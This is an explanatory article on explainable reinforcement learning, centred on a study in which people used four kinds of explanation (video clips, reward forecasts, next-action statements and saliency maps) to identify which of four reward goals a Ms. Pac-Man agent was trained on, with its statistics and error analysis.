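# Explanations of reinforcement-learning agents compared by how well people identify the agent's goal

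## Reinforcement-learning agents, their goals and explanations of their behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Researchers have used it to build agents that beat champions at Go and outscore people at many Atari video games, and they have begun to apply it to machines in the physical world. The trained agent is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to work out its reasons by inspecting them. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) try to present those reasons in a form people can use, such as a highlighted image, a sentence, a chart or a video.

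An explanation can be accurate and still leave its reader with the wrong idea of the agent's goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* by showing 100 people explanations of agents playing the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and asking them to pick each agent's goal from four options. People chose correctly 53.0% of the time with the best of four kinds of explanation and 22.5% of the time with the worst, compared with 25% for guessing. Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (2025), gives a fuller account of the experiment.

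### Observations, rewards and Q-values

Ms. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts chase her. The maze also holds four energy pills. Eating one turns the ghosts blue for a while, and during that time she can eat them instead of dying on contact. For an agent playing the game, the observation at each moment is the game screen, and an action is a move of the joystick. After each action the game returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from an observation. (Strictly, the state is the whole situation of the game and the observation is whatever part of it reaches the agent, but writers on Atari agents often use the two words for the same thing.)

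A policy that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would do badly, since a dot now may mean a ghost two steps later. Researchers therefore train agents to maximise their total reward over an episode, meaning one run of the game from start to finish. They usually give later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward that lies *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The Q-value is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy π from then on:

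$$G = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^{2} R_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G \mid s, a\right]$$

Here *G* is the discounted total from step *t* onwards, $R_{t+n}$ is the reward *n* steps after step *t*, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, which is needed because the game, the policy or both may be partly random.

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man stands at a junction, γ is 0.9, and only the next three steps count. If she goes left, she eats a dot, crosses an empty stretch, and eats a second dot. Going right takes her across two empty stretches to an energy pill. Going up takes her straight into a ghost, which ends the episode. If only dots earn reward, and each is worth 1, the Q-value of "left" is 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) = 1.81. "Right" and "up" both have a Q-value of 0, so the agent goes left.

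In a real game there are far too many possible screens for a table with a Q-value for each. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, puts a neural network in the table's place. The screen goes in, one Q-value per action comes out, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Training relies on a consistency condition: the Q-value of an action should equal the reward that follows it plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. The training program keeps a large memory of past steps, draws random batches from it, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides:

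$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_{\theta}(s,a) - \left(R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a')\right)\right)^{2}\right]$$

The network being trained has weights θ, and an older copy of it has weights θ′. The program updates the copy only occasionally, because a target that changed with every adjustment to θ could make learning unstable.

This process produces a few numbers. A person can't tell from a Q-value of 1.81 that it came from two dots, or when the agent would reach them. Some of the explanations compared in later work split that number back into its parts.

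### One game, four goals

The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards, and a researcher can rewrite it without changing the maze, the ghosts or the controls. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the new rule rewards. This is why Towers and colleagues could equate an agent's goal with the reward function it was trained to maximise. They wrote four reward functions for Ms. Pac-Man and trained a separate DQN on each for 10 million steps. The table lists them, with the Q-values each would give at the invented junction above.

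| Goal | Reward | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | +1 for each dot | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Survive | +0.5 for each timestep survived | 1.355 | 1.355 | 0 |
| Lose a Life | −0.5 for each timestep alive | −1.355 | −1.355 | 0 |

The maze is the same in every row, but the best move changes. The Lose a Life agent heads for the ghost because 0 is better than −1.355. Towers and colleagues deliberately included this goal, which makes no sense by the norms of the game, because someone debugging an agent has to recognise behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

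Behaviour is an imperfect guide to a reward function. Septon and colleagues, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), trained Pac-Man agents to prefer normal pills (the dots), power pills or blue ghosts. An agent trained without any such preference concentrated on normal pills, presumably because there were so many of them, although each one earned it less reward than any other item. An observer who assumed that the item it pursued most often carried the highest reward would have been wrong.

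Q-values also indicate when a choice matters. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used them to pick out the moments worth showing to a person who wants to judge an agent. Their measure, the importance of a state, is the gap between its highest and its lowest Q-value:

$$I(s) = \max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a state as important if a wrong action there significantly reduces future reward. The junction has an importance of 1.81 for the Eat Dots agent and 1.355 for the Survive agent. Septon and colleagues used a variant, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which makes the junction unimportant for the Survive agent. Left and right are equally safe, so the difference is 0, even though going up would be fatal.

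Neither version picks out the states where a person would most want an explanation. When *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the first formula to a miniature Pac-Man whose task was to eat, the formula gave high scores to positions directly beside the food. The choice of move has large consequences there, but Pac-Man needs little guidance to make it.

### What an explanation describes

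Explanations of agents differ most in their subject matter. Some describe the input by marking the parts of the screen that influenced a decision. Others state the next action, show the behaviour likely to follow, or forecast the reward. Explanations also differ in medium and scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a turn at a junction, while a global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole.

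| Explanation | What it describes | Medium | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The input: parts of the screen that most influence the agent's choice | Image | Local |
| Optimal Action Description | The next action | Text | Local |
| Counterfactual explanation | An altered input for which the agent would have acted differently | Image or text | Local |
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | Future behaviour: what the agent did after the most similar recorded situation | Video | Local |
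| Trajectory summary | Behaviour over many episodes | Video or text | Global |
| Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD) Summarisation | Future reward, timestep by timestep | Chart and text | Local |
| Reward-component decomposition | Future reward, source by source | Chart | Local |

Other schemes exist, and the field has not settled on one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classifies methods first by what they explain and then by how. It lists 176 works that explain the policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from earlier work on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), where a method explains either one decision or the whole model. The lack of work on sequences is a problem for anyone interested in goals,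 because a single step towards a ghost could be a blunder, a detour or the start of a deliberate death, and an observer has to see the next few seconds of play to tell which.

### Predicting the next action

Researchers need a question with a right answer to test whether an explanation works. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the label is the right answer. An agent's training has no such labels, because many different courses of action may turn out well. But researchers can always put the agent in a state and record its action. According to Towers and colleagues, this is why earlier studies have mostly asked people to predict the agent's next action.

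Towers reviews two examples of this format in the thesis. Silva and colleagues (2019) asked 15 participants to work out what a policy would do in five states of CartPole, a toy problem about balancing a pole on a cart. Madumal and colleagues (2020) asked 120 participants eight questions about what an agent would do next in the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants did best with an explanation built on cause and effect, scoring 11 points out of 16. The human study in *ReShap* (2026) still uses this format, giving participants selected states from Atari games and a readable version of the policy, and asking them to infer the agent's action.

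*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes the advantages and drawbacks of this test. The test is easy to check and works in almost any environment. But people may guess the action without the explanation, the test becomes unwieldy when an agent has very many actions to choose from, and one action reveals little when a task takes hundreds or thousands of them.

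The last objection is the one that matters for identifying goals, as the junction shows. The Eat Dots agent goes left there and the Survive agent may well do the same, so a participant who correctly predicts a left turn still has at least two possible goals to choose between. Conversely, someone who knows that the agent is trying to survive still cannot say whether it will turn left or right. Enough correct predictions in well-chosen states would in principle distinguish the goals, since only the Lose a Life agent goes up at this junction. But Gyevnar and Towers argue that in practice a person might have to go through hundreds of explanations and could still struggle to see the larger rationale.

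Part of the difficulty is that one action can have several true explanations, which differ in how far into the future they reach. Towers gives the example of a chess move that captures a rook, removes a defender of the enemy king and prepares a checkmate. Testing whether people can predict the agent's next action measures only whether they know what happens first.

Asking participants about the agent's goal takes extra work, because the researcher must devise several reward functions that lead to distinct behaviour, train an agent on each, and describe the functions in words that participants understand. Neither a question about the agent's next action nor one about its goal can fairly test an explanation that states the answer.

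### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most methods in the field have never been tested in either way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the preprint of a survey by Milani and colleagues, found user studies in 12 of 49 papers. The published version gives 16 of 74, the figure that Towers and colleagues cite. Towers's thesis gives 14 of 43. In the newest and largest count, from Saulières's October 2026 survey of papers up to 2024, 55 of 238 works in explainable reinforcement learning evaluated their method with a user study.

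These come to 24%, 22%, 33% and 23%. Towers describes the thesis's list as non-exhaustive, so its higher share probably reflects the choice of papers. The surveys overlap and cannot establish a trend, but nothing in them suggests that testing on people has become more common.

User studies are also rare in explainable AI more broadly. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers included a user study, while 77% proposed a new method. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between them is far too wide for such errors to explain. The researchers left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they note that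 user studies are more common.

These counts include every paper that ran a user study of any kind, so they overstate how much research has tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. Gyevnar and Towers observe that such studies commonly collect participants' opinions of an explanation, such as how understandable they found it, without measuring what it enabled them to do. Comparisons between methods are even rarer. Towers found that few papers released their code and that only a handful used earlier methods as a baseline, and concluded that nobody knew which existing method was best.

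## The goal-identification test and its overall results

In January 2025, Gyevnar and Towers proposed a way to test whether people can identify an agent's goal, but they did not run it. The test uses several agents with different rewards. A participant sees one state and an explanation of what one of the agents does there, then picks that agent's goal from a list. They illustrate the test with an invented game in which the agent controls a soldier, farmers tend crops, and skeletons try to kill everyone. The participant might have to decide whether the soldier is trying to protect a farmer, to kill skeletons and nothing else, or to die as soon as possible.

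They also considered asking about sub-goals, since someone debugging an agent may care more about what it is trying to do over the next few actions. But they knew of no objective method for establishing an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers might have to label states by hand according to what looked reasonable. Asking about the overall goal avoids this problem because the researchers wrote the reward function and therefore know the right answer, at least to the extent that the agent learned to pursue that goal.

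Other researchers had trained agents on different rewards and asked people about them. Huber and colleagues (2023), for instance, asked which items in Ms. Pac-Man mattered most to an agent. Towers objects in a June 2025 thesis that the goals in these tests overlapped a good deal, so people might have no way to distinguish two agents doing the same thing. The thesis contains the first run of the new test, which Towers and colleagues published that October in a workshop paper at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

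### Four agents in one maze

Towers and colleagues wanted goals that would lead to visibly different play and that laypeople would understand. They also wanted a range from the intuitive to the counterintuitive. The four reward functions differ in how often they pay out and in the play they should encourage:

| Goal | Reward | How often it arrives | Play it should encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | +1 for each dot | Every two or three timesteps | Clear the maze of dots while avoiding ghosts |
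| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 timesteps | Eat a pill, hunt the blue ghosts, then go for the next pill |
| Survive | +0.5 for each timestep survived | Every timestep | Keep away from ghosts and eat a pill when in danger |
| Lose a Life | −0.5 for each timestep alive | Every timestep | Run into a ghost, but avoid ghosts while they are blue |

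The agents' rewards differ more clearly than their behavior. An Eat Dots agent has to stay alive to keep eating, so it avoids ghosts much as the Survive agent does. The Survive agent eats energy pills for protection, so for a few seconds it can look like an agent rewarded for eating them. Even knowing exactly what an agent will do next can therefore leave more than one possible goal.

All four DQNs used an image-processing network from IMPALA, an earlier system. Ms. Pac-Man normally has several lives, but here an episode ended as soon as she lost one, because two of the goals concern only the loss of a life. An agent that had eaten all four energy pills would have had nothing left to pursue, so its episode ended 500 timesteps after the fourth pill, when the ghosts returned to their normal colour. The game always starts from the same position, which would have given the Lose a Life agent little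 variety to learn from, so Towers had another agent, trained on the ordinary score, play the first 100 to 400 timesteps for it.

### Twenty screens, each explained for four agents

A researcher who picks screens by hand can easily favour those that suit a particular explanation. Earlier studies mostly avoided this by using a formula to choose the most important states. Towers points out that the formula can choose screens that all look much alike.

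The thesis therefore uses a program that builds the set one screen at a time, choosing screens with a high product of importance and distance from the screens already in the set. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, compresses the agent's internal activity for each screen. The program measures the distance between these compressed versions rather than between the screens' pixels. Selecting on importance alone gave an average importance of 0.476 and an average distance of 0.162, while selecting on distance alone gave 0.234 and 0.372. The combined rule gave 0.408 and 0.296, keeping 86% of the importance achieved by selecting on importance alone and raising the distance by more than 80%.

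The final set contained 20 screens, five for each goal. Towers then put all four agents in each of the 20 situations, which makes 80 pairs of screen and agent, and generated four kinds of explanation for each pair, which makes 320 questions. Each of the 100 participants answered 16 of them. That comes to 1,600 answers, or five per question. (The balance was very slightly off. The published counts have between 97 and 102 answers for each combination of goal and explanation, where an exact balance would have given 100.)

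Pairing every screen with every agent is the most important feature of the design, because it prevents people from identifying the goal from the screen alone. Suppose a screen shows Ms. Pac-Man beside a long row of dots. If Towers had shown it only with an explanation of the Eat Dots agent, a participant could have ignored the explanation and answered correctly from the dots. Instead, the same screen appears equally often with each of the four agents, so answering "Eat Dots" because of the dots is right for only one of the four.

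The same reasoning applies to people who prefer one of the answers. Someone who always chose Survive would be right about every Survive agent and wrong about all the others, for an overall accuracy of 25%. Any strategy that ignores the explanation has the same expected accuracy, so an overall score well above 25% is evidence that people learned something from the explanation. Accuracy for a single goal, however, can be high just because participants liked that answer. Interpreting it requires a confusion matrix, a table that also counts how often people gave the same answer when it was wrong.

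Gyevnar and Towers had recommended that every study include a condition with no explanation, to check whether people do better than chance without one. Towers and colleagues did not run such a condition, but the pairing of screens and agents determines what its result should be on average. The study's Optimal Action Description (OAD) also serves as a baseline. It is a plain description of the agent's next action, which Gyevnar and Towers had suggested for this purpose.

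### What a participant did

Towers and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to recruit people in North America and the UK who spoke English as a first language and had at least finished secondary school. Each participant received £5, or about £21 an hour at the median completion time of 14 minutes and 8 seconds.

Of the 100 participants, 69 had a university degree and 51 reported that they had played Ms. Pac-Man and understood it well. Only three had never played it, but 61 had no experience with AI.

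After giving consent and answering questions about themselves, participants read an outline of the task, which used the word "strategy" instead of the paper's term, "goal". They then answered two comprehension questions, one about the purpose of the survey and one that required them to match a description to a strategy. The survey ended only for people who got both wrong, so this check would have removed only those who were badly confused or not reading.

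The rest of the survey had four parts, one for each kind of explanation, in random order. Towers had developed two of the four in the same doctoral research: the Dataset Similarity Explanation (DSE), which is a video, and TRD Summarisation, which here forecast the agent's rewards over the next 40 timesteps. The other two, OAD and a type of saliency map called Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), served as comparisons.

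Each part began with a description of the explanation and a question to check that the participant had understood it. The participant then answered four goal-identification questions. For each, they looked at a screen and an explanation, chose one of the four goals, and rated their confidence, while a hidden timer ran. At the end, they rated the explanation as a whole.

Participants never learned whether their answers were right, and there is no sign that they improved with practice. Average accuracy was 31.7% on the first of the 16 questions and 30.7% on the last. They got faster, from over 30 seconds on the first question to around 15 on the last, though they slowed down each time a new kind of explanation appeared.

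### Accuracy compared with guessing

Each kind of explanation received 400 answers, so guessing should produce about 100 correct ones, give or take some luck. If every answer is independent of the others, the standard deviation of that number is

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 8.7$$

and 95% of the time guessing would give somewhere between 83 and 117 correct answers. The table sets the results Towers and colleagues obtained against that standard.

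| Explanation | Correct answers out of 400 | Reported accuracy | Standard deviations from guessing | Participants with at least 1 of 4 right | Participants with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE (video) | 213 | 53.0% | +13.0 | 91 | 44 |
| TRD Summarisation (reward forecast) | 140 | 34.9% | +4.6 | 87 | 9 |
| OAD (next action) | 115 | 28.7% | +1.7 | 72 | 8 |
| SARFA (saliency map) | 91 | 22.5% | −1.0 | 67 | 5 |
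| *Expected from guessing* | *100* | *25%* | *0* | *68* | *5* |

(The reported percentages differ from the counts by up to a quarter of a point, since 213 out of 400 is 53.25%. The difference is too small to matter.)

Luck cannot plausibly explain the result with the videos, and it is very unlikely to explain the result with the reward forecasts. It could more easily explain the results with OAD, which told people the agent's next action, and SARFA, which showed them saliency maps. Guessing would give 100 correct answers out of 400 on average, and would land at least as far from 100 as OAD did about one time in ten, and at least as far as SARFA did about one time in three. People may have learned a little from OAD, but 400 answers are too few to establish it. There is also no good evidence that SARFA made people worse than guessing overall, even though their score with it was below 25%.

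This calculation treats the answers as independent, but they are not. Each participant gave four answers for each kind of explanation, and about five people answered each question, so one careful participant or one unusually clear video affects several answers. The real margin for luck is therefore probably wider than 8.7, but it would have to be more than twice as wide for guessing to explain TRD Summarisation's result.

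Counting participants instead of answers avoids part of the problem, because each person then counts only once. Someone who guesses has a 0.75⁴, or 32%, chance of getting all four questions wrong, so about 68 in 100 people would get at least one right by guessing. The videos and the reward forecasts are both far above this, at 91 and 87 in 100. OAD and SARFA, at 72 and 67, are close to what guessing would produce.

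The two successful explanations differ in how many participants got three or four answers right. About 5 in 100 people would do so by guessing. With the videos, 44 people did, 11 of them with a perfect score. With TRD Summarisation's reward forecasts, only 9 did, hardly more than with OAD. The forecasts helped many people get one or two answers right, but very few could use them reliably.

That pattern helps to resolve an apparent contradiction in the paper. In the abstract, Towers and colleagues write that only one of the four explanations "achieved greater than random accuracy for the tested goals". This would be wrong as a statement about overall accuracy, since TRD Summarisation also beat chance. They are more precise in the discussion, where they say that only DSE was significantly above chance for *all* the goals. Participants who saw a reward forecast recognised the Lose a Life agent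 about half the time and were close to guessing on the other three. On average, one of the four reward-forecast questions each participant answered was about a Lose a Life agent. Recognising that one and guessing the rest would usually yield at least one right answer and seldom three, which matches the counts.

The ranking is more certain at the top than in the middle. DSE has 73 more correct answers than TRD Summarisation, a gap of more than five standard deviations of the difference (again treating the answers as independent). TRD Summarisation has 25 more than OAD, a gap of slightly under two standard deviations. OAD, the study's working baseline, tells people which way the agent will move next, and 28.7% of answers were correct with it. TRD Summarisation, which forecasts the agent's next 40 rewards, added about six points, though that gain could be partly due to chance.

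### Differences between participants

Participants answered 34.9% of the questions correctly across all four kinds of explanation. Individual scores ranged from one to nine correct answers out of 16.

Experience with AI did not help participants, who averaged 33.0% with it and 36.2% without it. Knowing the game did not help either. People who understood Ms. Pac-Man well scored 34.6%, compared with 35.6% for those who had played it once or twice. Towers tried to predict accuracy from age, gender, education, and experience with AI and the game, which together accounted for 22% of the variation between participants. A model with that many categories and only 100 people would be expected to account for about 13% even if none of these characteristics had any effect, so they explain little of the variation. The low scores are therefore hard to attribute to recruiting people who knew too little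 about the subject, although only three participants had a doctorate or professional degree, and the survey did not separate AI researchers from people who had taken a course.

The time people spent was a somewhat better guide to their accuracy. Most took between three and six minutes over the 16 questions, and total time correlated with accuracy at 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, and it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. But almost everyone who took more than eight minutes scored above 35%, and Towers suspects that some of the faster participants picked answers at random. If so, they would have pulled every explanation's accuracy towards 25%, and the videos and reward forecasts may have been more useful to people who paid attention than to participants on average. Slowing down might not have helped the others, though, since people who found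 the task easier to follow may also have been more willing to spend time on it.

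## Video clips of what the agent did in similar situations

A Dataset Similarity Explanation (DSE) is a video of what the agent did earlier in a situation similar to the one on the screen. If the screen shows Ms. Pac-Man at a junction, for example, the viewer watches a stretch of play that began at a similar junction. The video has no commentary or highlighting, so people reached 53.0% accuracy with DSE by watching the agent play.

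### How the program finds a clip

Towers starts from a recording of the agent's play, stored as a list of observations and actions in the order they occurred, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on. A program called an encoder, written E, turns each observation into a short list of numbers, or vector. Similar situations should get similar vectors. The program encodes the observation that needs explaining, ô, in the same way and looks for the recorded observation with the nearest vector:

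$$i^{*} = \arg\min_{i} \lVert E(o_i) - E(\hat{o}) \rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and i* is the position in the recording where that distance is smallest. The program then plays the recording from there for the next *n* steps.

One clip may not be representative, because both the game and the agent can be partly random. The agents follow an "epsilon-greedy" policy, so they occasionally take a random action instead of the one with the highest Q-value. DSE can therefore show several clips. But the second-nearest observation is usually the frame just before or after the nearest one, and a clip starting there would repeat almost all of the first. To avoid this, the program excludes every observation within *n* steps of the one it has already chosen and searches again among the rest.

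Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers, the observation to explain has the vector (2, 3), and *n* is 50. The recording contains these four observations, among others that are farther away:

| Step in the recording | Vector | Distance from (2, 3) | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | (2.0, 3.5) | 0.5 | Plays the first clip from here |
| 402 | (2.0, 3.6) | 0.6 | Skips it, because steps 350 to 450 are now masked |
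| 1,310 | (2.6, 3.8) | 1.0 | Plays the second clip from here |
| 900 | (5.0, 7.0) | 5.0 | Would play a third clip from here, if asked for one |

The third clip would begin in a situation ten times as far from the original as the first clip's, but the viewer would have no way to know that.

### What counts as similar

The encoder works on the activity of a hidden layer in the agent's neural network, between the input screen and the output Q-values, rather than on the screen's pixels. Two screens count as similar if they produce similar activity in that layer, even if they look different to a person.

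For the first version of DSE, Towers borrowed an encoder that Zahavy and colleagues had used in 2016. Principal component analysis (PCA) first keeps only the directions in which the network's activity varies most. t-SNE then arranges the results on a map in a way that tends to keep close neighbours together. The map is good for visualising the data but awkward to search, because distances between far-apart points mean little. Standard t-SNE also has no rule for placing a new observation on a finished map, which is a problem because the observation to explain is normally new.

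For the goal-identification test, Towers replaced both stages with an autoencoder, the kind of network that also helped choose the 20 screens. Towers collected 40,000 observations from all four agents' play, ran them through each agent's network, and recorded the hidden activity. The autoencoder compressed that activity through a layer of 128 units into 16 numbers. Once trained, it can encode a new observation directly.

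An autoencoder learns to preserve whatever helps it rebuild the activity, which may not be what matters most for the agent's next few moves. It could in principle give nearly the same 16 numbers to two situations that call for opposite moves. Towers did not set out to compare encoders, so it is unclear how much of the 53.0% depended on the autoencoder.

### The length of a clip

Towers first used DSE in a survey of people's preferences, with agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Participants saw two five-second clips, each with 50 frames played at 10 frames per second. Towers considered this a reasonable compromise between ten one-second clips, which would show many possible futures but be hard to follow, and a single ten-second clip. Neither the thesis nor the later paper gives the length of the clips in the goal-identification test, which may have been different.

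Clip length matters because the four goals take different amounts of time to show in an agent's behavior. In 50 timesteps, an Eat Dots agent would typically earn about 20 rewards and an Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts agent about two. The ghosts stay blue for 500 timesteps, so a 50-step clip that begins soon after Ms. Pac-Man eats a pill would end long before they became dangerous again.

Towers also designed a version without a fixed length. It divides the agent's play into "skills", such as moving left to hit the ball in Breakout, and shows one skill from start to finish. But some of the skills the program identified lasted only a couple of actions and others lasted hundreds, so Towers had to cap the length of the videos.

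### Accuracy by goal

Towers and colleagues found that participants identified some goals correctly much more often than others. The table shows how often participants who watched a video gave each answer, with correct answers in bold.

| Agent's true goal | Answered Eat Dots | Answered Energy Pills and Ghosts | Answered Survive | Answered Lose a Life | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
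| Eat Dots | **41** | 46 | 9 | 3 | 40.5% |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | 14 | **69** | 9 | 8 | 69.3% |
| Survive | 13 | 10 | **58** | 19 | 58.0% |
| Lose a Life | 7 | 28 | 21 | **45** | 44.1% |
| *Times people gave this answer* | *75* | *153* | *97* | *75* | |
| *Share of those answers that were right* | *55%* | *45%* | *60%* | *60%* | |

Even the lowest of these accuracies, for Eat Dots, is about three and a half standard deviations above the 25% expected from guessing. With about 100 answers per goal, the standard deviation for guessing is 4.3 percentage points.

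The 69.3% accuracy for Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts overstates how well participants recognised that agent. They gave that answer 153 times, although it was correct for only about 100 of the questions, so they were wrong more often than right. Some of the 69 correct answers must have come from people who would have chosen pills and ghosts for almost any lively clip. Accuracy for Survive was lower, at 58%, but participants chose Survive for the other three agents only 13% of the time, a difference of 45 percentage points. For Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts the figures are 69% and 28%, a difference of 41. By this measure, participants recognised the Survive agent at least as well as the Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts agent.

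Participants were better at recognising the general type of goal than the exact one. Two of the goals involve eating things, and two concern only whether Ms. Pac-Man lives or dies. Participants chose a goal from the right pair in 313 of 400 answers (78%), where guessing would give 50%. Of their 187 wrong answers, 100 named the other goal in the right pair.

### Dots mistaken for energy pills and ghosts

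The most common mistake was to say that the Eat Dots agent's goal was energy pills and ghosts. Participants made this mistake 46 times and named the right goal 41 times. Only 14 people made the opposite mistake of saying that the pill-and-ghost agent's goal was dots.

Towers and colleagues attribute such errors to overlap between the goals. That explains why people confused the two agents, but not why they mostly made the mistake in one direction. A likely reason is that dots are nearly everywhere in the maze, so an agent with any goal eats them as it moves around. Viewers who see this in every clip may stop treating it as evidence of the agent's goal. Energy pills are rare, and eating one turns the ghosts blue. An Eat Dots agent will eat any pill in its way as it clears a corridor, even though the pill earns it no reward, and a viewer could reasonably mistake the most striking event in the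 clip for the agent's goal.

The errors about the Lose a Life agent have a similar explanation. Participants answered 28 times that its goal was to eat energy pills and ghosts, perhaps because agents with either goal run towards ghosts. The ghosts are blue when an agent can eat them, but one participant complained that the video was small and difficult to see. Another 21 answers were Survive. Touching a blue ghost would not kill the Lose a Life agent, so it should keep away from ghosts while they are blue, and a short clip from that period would show only an agent avoiding ghosts.

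### Did the agent mean to be eaten?

Participants could comment on each kind of explanation, and ten of the 100 commented on the videos. A few comments were general, and one person found the videos easier than the pictures or the written explanations. Others had trouble deciding what they had seen. One thought the agent could be using two strategies at once and wanted to watch the clips several times. Another wrote that the videos "weren't long enough to accurately judge the strategy". A third noticed that their first impression seemed to depend on which way the agent was facing, so they may have been judging from a single frame rather than the play that followed.

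In one comment listed by Towers, someone said they sometimes could not tell whether an agent's goal was to be caught by a ghost or whether it had tried to escape and was "just a little bit rubbish".

The answer depends on how competent the agent is. Suppose a clip ends with Ms. Pac-Man running into a ghost, and that this happens in 90% of the clips of a Lose a Life agent and 30% of the clips of a clumsy Survive agent. A viewer who considers only these two goals, and thought them equally likely beforehand, should now put the probability that the agent wanted to die at

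$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 75\%$$

If the Survive agent were skilful and died in only 5% of its clips, the same collision would make it 95% likely that the agent was playing to die. That probability also depends on the viewer's prior expectations. With the clumsy Survive agent, a viewer who initially thought an agent was four times as likely to be playing to survive as to be playing to die should put it at only 43%, and would choose Survive.

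People can often infer a goal from a failed attempt to achieve it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that does the same. It models the agent as a limited planner that keeps revising its plans. It inferred goals accurately, and better than earlier methods, even from behaviour that included failures and backtracking. The program had a model of how agents make mistakes, but participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study watched four videos, often of different agents, so they had little opportunity to learn how often each agent made them.

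Towers and colleagues report that the agents sometimes made moves that looked poor to a person who knew their goal. The researchers suggest that a stronger training method and a longer run, perhaps 200 million steps instead of 10 million, might reduce the problem. If so, part of the 47% error rate with DSE is due to the agents rather than the explanation.

Towers thinks the comments about the videos point to things a future survey could fix, such as the videos' size and length, and not to a systemic problem with DSE. That seems right for most of the comments, but less so for the question about intent. A longer clip would not necessarily help, because an episode ended as soon as Ms. Pac-Man died. Seeing her run into ghosts in several episodes would be better evidence, and DSE can provide that by showing more clips. There is also no sign that people could resolve the ambiguity by looking for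 longer, since right and wrong answers about the videos took similar amounts of time.

### Does DSE work because it shows the future?

Towers and colleagues group the four explanations into two that concern the future, DSE and TRD Summarisation, and two that concern only the next action. People identified the agent's goal more accurately with the first two, which may suggest, but doesn't prove, that they need information about the future to do so.

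The results support this only in part. TRD Summarisation, the reward forecast, also describes the future, but people were 18 points less accurate with it than with DSE's video clips, and only six points more accurate than with a plain statement of the next action. In this study, therefore, showing video instead of a reward forecast improved accuracy more than showing a reward forecast instead of the next action.

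Video clips may help people identify the agent's goal because they show behaviour, which people are used to interpreting. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites evidence that infants as young as six months distinguish a person's intentional actions from the motion of an inanimate object. Reading a chart of expected rewards is much less familiar. Participants in the goal-identification test seem to have wanted movement when it was absent, and one wrote that saliency maps made it "harder to tell with just an image rather than a video".

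An observer can also infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without knowing anything about how it makes decisions. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict what other agents would do next from their past behaviour. Each agent had fixed preferences among several objects, and ToMnet learned to infer which object an agent was after, even when it saw only part of the agent's earlier path. It had no access to the agents' internal workings and did not have to work out their reward functions explicitly. Its task was easier in one respect, because these agents always acted optimally and made no accidental moves.

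DSE is close to this arrangement. The agent's network helps select the clip, but the viewer sees only the agent's behaviour. Someone who watches Ms. Pac-Man flee from three ghosts may correctly answer Survive without learning which ghost made her turn, how the agent weighed the alternatives, or what it would have done if one of the ghosts had been blue. Such a clip is enough for someone who needs to know which of several goals an agent has learned, but not for someone who already knows the goal and wants to find out why the agent made a particular mistake.

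The similarity search may have contributed little. A clip of the same agent from elsewhere in the maze might have revealed its goal just as well, and Towers and colleagues did not test ordinary videos of the agents for comparison.

People's readiness to see purposes in behaviour can also lead them to infer goals that an agent doesn't have. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) describes an experiment in which observers watched reinforcement-learning agents learning a task. Some inferred that an agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety. People could make the same mistake about an Eat Dots agent, since it has to avoid ghosts to keep eating. The goal-identification test limited such mistakes by offering only four answers, each of which was the goal of one of the agents. A person who watched the clips without such a list could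 come up with many more goals that fit the behaviour.

### When a clip misleads

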